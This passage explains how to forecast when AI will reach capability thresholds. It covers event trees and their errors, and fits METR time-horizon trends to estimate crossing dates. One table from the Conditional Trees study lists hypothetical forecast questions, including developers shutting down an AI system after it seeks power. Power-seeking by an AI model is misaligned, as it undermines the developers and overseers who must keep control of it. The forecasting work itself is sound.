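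The estimates for learning and for chip and power production show how an event tree can handle unknown requirements. The chip and power estimate starts with how much AGI would need. It treats seven levels as equally likely, from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which factories cut chips) to over a billion, with power needs rising in step. Multiplying the chance of making enough wafers by the chance of building enough power stations gives a probability for each level. These probabilities range from 98% at the two lowest levels to under 1% at the two highest, and they average 46%.

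Averaging the wafer and power probabilities separately would have given 51% and 57%, whose product is only 29%. That is too low because an AGI that needs few chips will also need little power. Splitting a node by the size of the requirement, and then summing over the cases, accounts for this correlation.

They built the 16% for running costs in the same way, from two unknowns: how much computing AGI needs compared with a brain, and how much cheaper computing will get. They gave hardware a 50% chance of becoming ten times cheaper to run, 40% for a hundred times, 6% for a thousand times and 2% for ten thousand times, with 2% for no improvement. If hardware improves a hundredfold, AGI must make do with a thousandth of a brain's computing to reach the 100,000-fold saving. The sum is

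0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.156.

However, the paper gives inconsistent figures here. One passage puts the chance that a thousandth of a brain will be enough at no more than 20%, the figure used in this sum. Another puts it at about 30%, and gives 20% for a ten-thousandth. Those higher figures would raise the node from 16% to 26% and the final forecast from 0.40% to 0.64%. The forecast would still be below 1%, as the paper claims, but it would change more than if regulation were left out altogether.

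### What each group of nodes contributes

The first five nodes are technical and the other five are derailments. Multiplying the groups separately shows where the low total comes from.

| Nodes included | Product |
|---|---|
| Five technical nodes | 1.06% |
| Five derailment nodes | 37.7% |
| All ten | 0.40% |
| All except regulation | 0.57% |
| All except running costs | 2.5% |

Removing the regulation node, as a reader might who thinks governments will do nothing to slow AI, raises the forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing all five derailment nodes raises it to only about 1%. For the forecast to reach 10% with the derailment nodes unchanged, the geometric mean of the technical nodes would have to be 77%, compared with 40% in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates.

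Regulation changes the total by so few percentage points here only because the technical nodes have such low probabilities. Removing a 70% node always multiplies the total by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. That raises the total from 0.40% to 0.57% in this tree, but it would raise it from 38% to 54% if all five technical nodes were certain. Someone who is confident about the technology should therefore spend much more time on the regulation estimate than this tree would suggest.

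Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own probabilities. A reader who thinks a step is unnecessary can set its probability to 100%. If several steps would all succeed or fail together, the reader can keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. As an extreme case, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders double every technical probability, capped at 100%, and remove both human and AI decisions to slow down. They describe the result as barely above 10%, but the probabilities multiply to 14%.

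They also ran the tree for 2100 and got 41%. The technical nodes multiply to 57%, more than 50 times their 2043 value, while the derailment nodes nearly double to 72%. They dropped the learning node because AGIs invented by 2060 or 2070 would have time to learn at human speed, and they raised all five derailment nodes because a war or ban lasting decades could still end in time. The two runs give two points on a distribution over dates, with the median after 2100.

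Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their derailment estimates on the assumption that AGI, if it arrived by 2043, would probably come in the last few years before then. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to lower the derailment risks substantially, since there would be less time for a war or pandemic. The 3% yearly risk of conflict over Taiwan, for example, comes to 14% over five years. Critics have objected to other parts of the tree, especially the number of separate steps it requires.

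### Choosing nodes by the value of information

A forecaster can also choose nodes by asking which events would most change the forecast if they happened, whether or not those events are necessary. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this approach at the Forecasting Research Institute. They applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, rather than to a capability threshold, but the method works for any yes-or-no question.

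The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees usually named an event that was at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030 and would greatly raise their estimate of the risk, then named stronger warning signs for two later dates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them.

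Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The team used these quick forecasts, and rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose 13 questions for a full survey. Two of the 13 came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for comparison. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, while 11 experts each answered a random few. A later round, for superforecasters only, included two more of the original 75 questions. On average, the superforecasters, who were sceptics, put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, while the experts, who were concerned, put it at about 17%.

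A question has a high value of information if its answer is uncertain and would move the forecast a long way. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a probability is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

If U is the outcome the forecaster cares about and c is the event in the question, then

value of c = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U | c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U | not c))].

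This is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. Dividing by H(P(U)) gives the share of the original uncertainty that the forecaster expects the answer to remove. McCaslin and colleagues ranked questions by this share because a forecaster who starts out nearly certain has little uncertainty to remove.

In the accounting firm's original three-node tree, finding out whether researchers will fix the error problem would remove 62% of the uncertainty about the threshold, compared with 24% for finding out whether developers will get enough chips and power. The firm should therefore follow research on reliability more closely than news about chip factories.

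These were the five highest-ranked questions for each group:

| Rank | Sceptical superforecasters | Share of uncertainty removed | Concerned experts | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.3% | No AI is both highly capable and aligned (reliably doing what people intend), by 2070 | 14.7% |
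| 2 | AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 3.6% | Spending on computing is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 10.2% |
| 3 | Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | Machines match human intelligence, by 2040 | 4.2% |
| 4 | Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 3.0% |
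| 5 | Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.4% | AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 1.3% |

The sceptics' top two questions are about real harm done by AI, while the experts' top two are about whether anyone has solved alignment. The experts never rated the sceptics' top question because it was in the later round. So few people took part that the order could easily have been different, and no difference between questions' average scores was statistically significant in either group.

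The question about AI cutting people off ranks second largely because of one superforecaster. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the formula, learning the answer would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues kept the outlier because it might represent a real minority view in such a small group.

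The interviews seem to have produced better questions than those already popular on forecasting sites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

The answers to different questions may be related, so building a tree requires probabilities for combinations of answers, not just scores for single questions. McCaslin and colleagues therefore took four high-scoring questions and asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The 16 combination probabilities had to add up to 100%, and a spreadsheet summed the risk across combinations to show each forecaster the overall extinction risk their answers implied. The average was 0.94%. The risk would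 be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

The study's survey form included another check that is useful for any tree. It prompted people to revise their answers if P(c) × P(U | c) exceeded P(U), since one path to an outcome can't be more likely than the outcome itself. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance, and gives reaching the threshold an 80% chance if that event happens, can't put the overall chance of reaching the threshold at 30%, because this path alone has a 40% chance.

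## Common errors in event trees

An event tree can pass every consistency check and still give a badly wrong total. Some of the known errors push the total up, but most push it down, which is why critics distrust long trees that end in small numbers.

### Small underestimates compound

In an event tree with ten steps, giving each step a probability of 0.9 produces a total probability of 35%, and giving each 0.8 produces 11%. Few forecasters can reliably tell a 0.9 chance from a 0.8 chance, yet the choice changes the answer by a factor of three. A forecaster who is unwilling to go above 0.9 for any step can't get a total above 35% with ten steps, or above 12% with twenty, however likely the event is.

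Some arguments reach a small probability by listing many stages, giving each a probability and multiplying them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* retells his main example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's estimates then implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

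The article allows that 2% may have been a fair forecast in August. It attributes the error to the last two stages, because a candidate who has passed the first four is much stronger than the one Silver had in mind. To match the markets, Silver would have needed probabilities of roughly 80% and 90% for those stages. Yudkowsky argues that people avoid such high probabilities and choose ones closer to the middle, so anyone can lower the final probability by adding stages, and a motivated sceptic will want to. He concludes that nobody should use the method.

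Raising every probability is risky, because people who give high probabilities are often overconfident. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. They were right 66% of the time when they gave odds of 10 to 1 (91% confidence), and 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1 (99%). These were questions of fact rather than conditional forecasts, but the results give little reason to trust a forecaster's 0.99.

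Using fewer nodes is safer. A step should have its own node only if the forecaster has separate evidence about it. A quick check is to calculate the average probability per node that would give a sensible total. If the accounting firm's forecaster had spread the same 50% over ten steps, the steps would have needed an average probability of about 0.93. A forecaster who would rarely assign a probability that high should not use ten steps.

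Yudkowsky's other example was a tree by the blogger Jeff Kaufman for the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death is later revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He accepts that the pitfalls are real but thinks two examples are too few to condemn a method. He points out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the rates at which customers pass each step towards a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. His example gives weaker support to event trees for AI, because a business can measure its rates on past customers.

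Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of the objection. They name two ways their tree could be unfair, omitting parallel paths and using probabilities that aren't fully conditional, and they deny doing either. When a critic called 0.4% far too low, they answered that the product is small because they are uncertain about each step, and that the critic was the one claiming high confidence. But 0.4% is a very confident forecast that the event won't happen. Uncertainty about ten steps justifies it only if all the steps are necessary and success at one is only weak evidence of success at the next.

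### Steps that share a cause

Suppose two steps each have a 0.5 chance, and both depend on whether investment in AI stays high. If it does, each step has a 0.9 chance. If it doesn't, each has a 0.1 chance. The two cases are equally likely, and nothing else links the steps. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.25, but the right answer is

P(both) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

Success at the first step is evidence that investment has stayed high. It raises the probability of high investment from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of success at the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With ten such steps, the correct conditional probabilities are 0.50, 0.82, 0.89 and then about 0.90 for each remaining step. Their product is 17%, compared with 0.1% if every step is assigned 0.5.

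A likely sign of this error is several nodes with middling probabilities that depend on the same money, hardware or ideas. Forecasters can fix this by making the shared cause its own node, placed before the steps it affects. In the example, the tree would first split on investment, then have two nodes at 0.9 on one branch and two at 0.1 on the other.

Shared causes also make joint failures more likely. Slovic and colleagues report that the electrical cables for several safety systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. Multiplying five small failure probabilities would have made this seem almost impossible.

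To check for this error, the forecaster can write each node's unconditional probability next to its conditional one. If the two columns are nearly the same, the forecaster probably hasn't imagined the earlier steps succeeding. In a world on track for AGI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect chips to be much cheaper and companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They also expect higher risks from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, so conditioning on success lowers some nodes' probabilities and raises others.

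One of the critics objected to the depression node, which starts from a historical rate of one severe depression every 200 years. The critic argued that depressions should be rarer in a world where AI already does much of the work, and that perhaps only one in ten would derail AGI, rather than the one in two assumed. The objection is reasonable, but using one in ten only raises the node's probability from 95% to 99% and the final forecast from 0.40% to 0.42%.

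The same critic's objection about chip and power production matters more. If AGI is cheap and can run good robots, it should be able to help build the factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that an AGI can't help build the hardware needed to create it, so the estimate for this node can include help only from its weaker or more expensive predecessors. The critic answered that those predecessors should be doing a lot of research by 2030 or 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but expected only a modest speed-up. If AI did half the work at a lab of 400 people, the lab would have the output of 800 but would still have to wait for computing power to run its experiments.

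The dispute is therefore about how much partly automated research speeds up progress. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This supports the critic's view on algorithms, but it provides little evidence about how fast companies can build chip factories.

Even careful forecasters will find full conditioning hard. Yudkowsky suspects that people revise their views less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Kaufman concedes that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

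### Missing routes and one-sided shocks

If a tree omits a way of reaching the threshold, its total probability is too low even when every probability in it is right. Such an omission is easiest to make when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. One critic of the 2043 forecast illustrated this with five independent quantities, each equally likely to fall above or below its average in a symmetrical bell curve. Their sum has a 50% chance of being above its own average, but a forecaster who requires all five to be above average gets 1 ÷ 2^5, or about 3%.

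AI has many such trade-offs, since a better algorithm can make up for costly chips. The critic granted that the running-cost node combines software and hardware in this way, but asked what the separate 60% for algorithms covered. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained that it was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. That definition overlaps with the next two nodes, on learning speed and running costs, so a reader can't easily tell whether the same obstacle lowers the final probability twice. Before multiplying, a forecaster should define in a sentence for each node what would count as failure there and at no other node.

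The critic also proposed a way around the learning and robot nodes. An AI that is poor at physical work might still be good at research and help invent the methods that physical work requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that this was possible but doubted that it would be quick. They noted that self-driving cars had learned more slowly than human teenagers despite huge investment, because simulations of the road are imperfect and real feedback is expensive.

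Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their tree by saying that they chose generic steps that don't depend on a particular algorithm or timetable. They identify one firm technical assumption, that AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on transistors made in expensive factories. The steps they chose suit their target better than they would suit most others. Cheap robots are necessary if AI must do nearly all human work, but not if it must only do the research at an AI company. Anyone who uses the tree for a lower threshold therefore has to remove nodes as well as change the probabilities.

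Derailment nodes can lead to a related mistake, which is to count an event's harms but not its benefits. For instance, a critic pointed out that a war over Taiwan might also speed AI up. The tree has a node for the war's harm, but forecasters would have to spread any benefit over the other nodes, which they can easily forget to do. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked for a number, the critic gave perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion would make AGI by 2043 more likely. The critic thought the chance was higher for a war that began by about 2030 and close to zero for one that began in 2041.

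A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of reaching some threshold if there is no war, and war has a 40% chance. Suppose too that a war has a 75% chance of delaying AI past the deadline, a 20% chance of helping, which raises the chance of success to 70%, and a 5% chance of making no difference. Then

P(threshold) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.366.

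Counting only the harm gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The benefit adds less than two percentage points because the war so often causes a fatal delay. It would matter more with a milder shock, such as a government emergency programme that delays some companies and funds others. Forecasters can avoid this error by giving every shock three branches, for delay, no effect and speed-up, even if one of them is very unlikely.

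### How the drawing changes the numbers

Two forecasters with the same beliefs can get different totals because they drew different trees. The classic evidence is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree sorts the things that could go wrong into categories, and the one in this study showed why a car might fail to start. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays came from each category, including "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree with seven categories, while others saw a tree with three of the categories removed.

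People who noticed the gaps should have moved all the missing causes into "all other problems". They moved only a small part of them, according to the figures that Slovic and colleagues give:

| Participants | Categories removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
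| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. With the same categories missing, they moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students. Expertise helped but fell far short of correcting the error, though the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members. The right-hand column comes from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that the answers were inconsistent but not which were closer to the truth.

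In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. An AI forecaster who leaves out possible obstacles would make the opposite mistake to the one Yudkowsky describes and overestimate the probability of reaching the threshold.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a category more important when it was shown as two branches, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. A forecaster who splits "regulation" into "national laws" and "international agreements" may therefore give the two branches more total weight than the single branch had, despite learning nothing new.

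The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H, and s(A) is the strength for its alternative A, then

judged probability of H = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A)).

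Listing the particular cases a description covers, known as unpacking it, usually brings more evidence to mind. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", though both describe the same event.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a support of 2 to "AI reaches the threshold" and 3 to "AI doesn't". The judged probability of reaching the threshold is then 2/(2+3), or 40%. If a detailed list of obstacles doubles the support for "AI doesn't" to 6, the probability falls to 25%. If a list of routes to the threshold instead doubles the support for reaching it to 4, the probability rises to 57%.

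This is why the bias has no fixed direction. A tree that splits one path into many required steps tends to give too low a probability. A tree that adds up many alternative routes tends to give too high a one, since a forecaster who gave the whole event 30% may then give each of six routes 10%, for a total of 60%. Adding missing routes to correct the previous error can therefore push the estimate too high. Experiments on people's judgements don't settle the direction either. Support theory implies that the probabilities people give to an event and to its opposite should add up to 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below that.

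Catch-all "other" categories can together imply too high a probability of failure. In the first version of his cryonics tree, Kaufman had so many that they implied a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons", which he later corrected. *Support Theory* reports that unpacking distorts judgements of frequency less than judgements of probability. A forecaster can therefore partly guard against this error by asking, "In how many of 100 futures that got this far would the next step succeed?" instead of asking for a probability.

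### Checks on the finished tree

A few further checks apply to the total and not to single nodes:

1. **Estimate the whole directly.** Write down an overall probability before drawing the tree. If the tree's total is very different, find the nodes responsible and decide which figure to change. The direct estimate has no special authority, since it also depends on wording.
2. **Build a tree for the opposite outcome.** Ask a colleague to list the ways AI could miss the deadline and add up their probabilities, without seeing the first tree. If the accounting firm's success tree gives 57% and the failure tree gives 60%, the total of 117% shows that at least one is inflated. Scaling both down to fit gives 49% for success, but it is better to find the cause.
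3. **Redraw it with fewer nodes.** Merge the tree into three or four large steps and estimate those afresh. A total that jumps when the nodes merge depends on the drawing.
4. **Try the same style of tree on something that has happened.** A forecaster could list what had to go right, as of 2020, for AI to come close to human experts on MMLU by 2024. Hindsight will flatter the result, so a total near zero is a bad sign.
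5. **Decide in advance what total would change the decision.** Kaufman wanted cryonics to work and chose the probability at which he would sign up before he built his tree, which left him less room to adjust the nodes until he liked the answer.

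## Fitting a trend and reading off a date

A trend regression has no branches for a forecaster to forget, but it requires choices of its own, and several of them come before any fitting. The steps are:

1. Choose which models count.
2. Transform the scores so that past progress forms a straight line.
3. Choose the horizontal axis, either release date or training compute.
4. Fit the line.
5. Solve for the date at which the line reaches the threshold.
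6. Attach an interval to that date.

### Models, scale and axis

To forecast when the first AI will reach a threshold, a forecaster should fit the line only to record-setters. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) count a model as a record-setter if no earlier model scored higher. A fit to all releases also includes small, cheap models, so its slope depends partly on how many such models companies release. To forecast when a free model will be good enough, a forecaster should use a series of free models.

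Fitting a trend only to record-setting models leaves few data points. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and they put little confidence in a trend based on those years alone. Noisy measurements also let some models set records by luck, so a line through the records runs slightly too high.

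The right transformation depends on the scale. Time horizons need a logarithm, ECI scores need none, and percentages need an S-shaped curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so nobody can establish from a chart that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. A forecaster who only wants a crossing date doesn't need equal units. The transformed scores only need to have followed a straight line in the past and to keep following it up to the threshold.

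Release date is usually a more practical x-axis than training compute, which developers of closed models rarely disclose. A trend over release dates also reflects the effects of both better algorithms and bigger training runs. A forecaster who uses compute instead must also predict when developers will use enough of it to reach the threshold, and must account for algorithmic progress separately.

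*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic improvements add about 0.3 units a year to frontier capability even if compute stays fixed. By its central estimate, compute growing fivefold a year adds another 0.27. A forecaster who counted only the compute would therefore put each crossing date about twice as far away. The split is uncertain, since the paper's range for the algorithmic part is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

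### The line and its crossing date

For a time horizon h and a release date t, the model is

log₂ h = a + b × t,

where a is the intercept and b is the slope in doublings per year. The doubling time is 1 ÷ b years. If H is the threshold, then

crossing date = (log₂ H − a) ÷ b.

For the accounting firm, let t be the number of years since January 2025. The horizon was half an hour at that date, so a = −1, and it doubles twice a year, so b = 2. The threshold is 64 hours, and log₂ 64 = 6, so the line crosses it (6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.5 years after January 2025, in July 2028. This matches the earlier calculation, which counted doublings from the latest model, because the firm's points fall exactly on the line. When the latest model is above or below the line, the two methods give different dates.

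Kwa and colleagues fitted this equation by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the data points to the line. They found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

### Attaching an interval

A forecaster can be uncertain about where the line runs and about how far the next model will fall from it. If s is the typical miss and n the number of models, the standard errors at date t are

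for the line: s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)² ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

for a new model: s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

where tᵢ are the release dates and t̄ is their average. Suppose the firm's measurements typically miss the line by a quarter of a doubling, or about 19%. That is roughly the scatter that would produce the colleague's 80% range of five to eight months for the doubling time.

| Standard error, in doublings | July 2026 | July 2028 |
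|---|---|---|
| The line | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| A new model | 0.33 | 0.68 |

For a model released now, the largest source of uncertainty is how far single models scatter around the trend line. Two years out, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the slope, so it is almost the same for a single model as for the line itself. The distinction still affects what a forecaster should claim, because the first model to reach a threshold is likely to be above the line and so will tend to arrive somewhat before the line crosses the threshold.

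The interval for a crossing date is lopsided because the wait is the remaining distance divided by the slope. If the firm needs four more doublings at 2 a year, give or take 0.5, the central estimate of the wait is 24 months. At 2.5 doublings a year it is 19 months, and at 1.5 it is 32, so the same error in the slope moves the date five months earlier or eight months later. If the range of plausible slopes includes zero, the interval has no latest date.

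Forecasts of a score on a fixed date don't have this problem. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of that year, and she describes her method in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours, which are about equally far from 24 on a logarithmic scale.

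Forecasters can resample the data instead of using formulas. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitted the line to each. This method also handles errors that models share. If METR happens to pick easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the line moves up without getting steeper. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

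*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler allowed for error in those times, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that moves the crossing date by about five months. Giving harder tasks to stronger programmers could change the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had done this.

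### When will AI do a month of work?

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. The distance between the two is

log₂(167 ÷ 12) = 3.8 doublings.

The table gives the resulting dates for three doubling times, each close to a rate METR has found for some period. The last column starts from a later estimate.

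| Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Crossing date | Crossing date from 35 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27 months | May 2028 | March 2028 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 | August 2027 |
| 3 months | 11 months | January 2027 | June 2027 |

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the lower end would put the crossing date in October 2027, and the upper end would put it in July 2026. That 15-month gap is almost as large as the gap between the dates for the fastest and slowest doubling times in the table. Cotra adds that METR more often has to guess how long its longest tasks take humans, which makes estimates for the newest models even noisier.

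Starting from a fitted line reduces the influence of any one noisy measurement, but the line may lag behind real progress. Kwa and colleagues extended their 2019–2025 line to 167 hours and got mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The table's seven-month row uses almost the same slope but gives a date a year earlier. A line that doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 would have been below three hours in February 2026, but METR measured Opus 4.6 at about four times that. Some of the difference may come from METR's change of test version. The rest is either faster progress or a measurement that came out too high by chance, and a forecaster who starts from the latest model is assuming faster progress.

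Later models have passed the 12-hour starting point, including Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In its November 2026 update, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The same month, Naam reproduced Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, presumably at 50% success. Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, had derived the estimate from Anthropic's internal capability index.

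The last column of the table starts from the middle of Todd's range. This makes the slow forecast two months earlier and the fast ones three to five months later. If horizons had doubled every four months from 12 hours, they would have reached about 57 hours by November. Either growth was slower than that or the 12-hour estimate was too high, and METR's wide interval is consistent with both. We can't tell which from Todd's figure, because it was converted from another scale.

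The definition of the task can move the date as much as the trend does. Kwa and colleagues found horizons 4 to 6 times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, with nearly the same doubling time. Requiring 80% reliability would therefore add 8 to 10 months at a four-month doubling time. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. Measuring the month of work by the maintainers' pace instead of the contractors' would add 9 to 17 months.

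### Why percentages need an S-shaped curve

Suppose a benchmark's best score is 50% one year and 73% the next. A straight line through those scores gives 96% in the third year and an impossible 119% in the fourth. An S-shaped curve gives 88% and then 95%. To fit one, the forecaster replaces each score p with its log-odds and fits a line to those:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × t.

The crossing-date formula still works, with the log-odds of the threshold in place of log₂ H. In this example the log-odds start at zero and rise by one a year. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2, so the trend reaches it 2.2 years after the first score.

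The curve must level off at the highest score the benchmark allows. If faulty questions limit scores to 93%, as on MMLU, the forecaster has to divide each score by 0.93 before converting it to log-odds. With the same intercept and slope, the 90% threshold then has log-odds of 3.4, and the crossing date comes 14 months later. The ceiling affects the date much less when the threshold is well below it.

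The trend is also hard to fit at the bottom of the curve, because many different curves fit the data about equally well while every model scores near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. That would make the predicted dates for crossing a threshold on those benchmarks too late.

### Predicting a general score first

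A forecaster can fit the target benchmark directly against dates, or go through a general capability score. The two-step method fits a straight line from release date to the general score, then an S-shaped curve from the general score to the benchmark:

general score = c × t + d

benchmark score = σ(e × general score + f).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives another S-shaped curve in t, so the two-step method doesn't allow any new shape. Its advantage is that it can use more data, because the line can be fitted to data from models that nobody has tested on the target benchmark, and the curve to data from models that never set a record.

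Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods of this kind in February 2025. Each used release date or training compute as its input, with one of two general scores, Elo or PC-1, or with neither. Elo is a rating from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

Their backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical errors for record-setting models, in percentage points:

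| General score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When release date was the input, predicting through a general score cut the error by a quarter to a third. With compute as the input, PC-1 helped slightly, but Elo made the predictions much worse. Few models set records, so the measured errors are noisy, and some test periods were as short as two months. The backtest therefore provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

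Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three tests of AI agents, using release date and Elo because both were public for nearly all frontier models. SWE-Bench Verified tests the ability to fix real software bugs, Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, with a score of 1 for a human expert. Scores depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with their simple setup and 62% with the best public one. They forecast results for simple setups and the best ones separately, except on RE-Bench, where they had results only from simple setups.

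| Test and setup | Forecast for January 2026 | Threshold and central date | 95% interval for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, best setups | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench, best setups | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench, simple setup | 0.73 | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

All three intervals extend much further towards later dates than towards earlier ones. The RE-Bench interval, which is based on only eight models, is almost eight years long. With the simple setup, the forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028, the latter nearly two years later than with the best setups.

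All three central dates have now arrived or passed. In a comment on *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread by tdo (2025), Aaron Staley put the best SWE-Bench Verified score at about 75% when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. That was already far above the simple-setup forecast for the following January. To meet the 87% forecast, developers still had to cut the failure rate from 25% to 13% in five months. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because they fitted them mostly to models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

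### Extending the Rosetta Stone trend

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same idea to a longer series. On its scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Record-setting models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this trend three years gives a score of around 4.4 in October 2028.

To give that number a meaning, the paper fits a second line, from capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon:

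time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

The fit explains 85% of the variation in log horizons. Fits using a single benchmark explained a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks that had enough data. At 0.55 units a year, the equation implies a doubling time of about four months.

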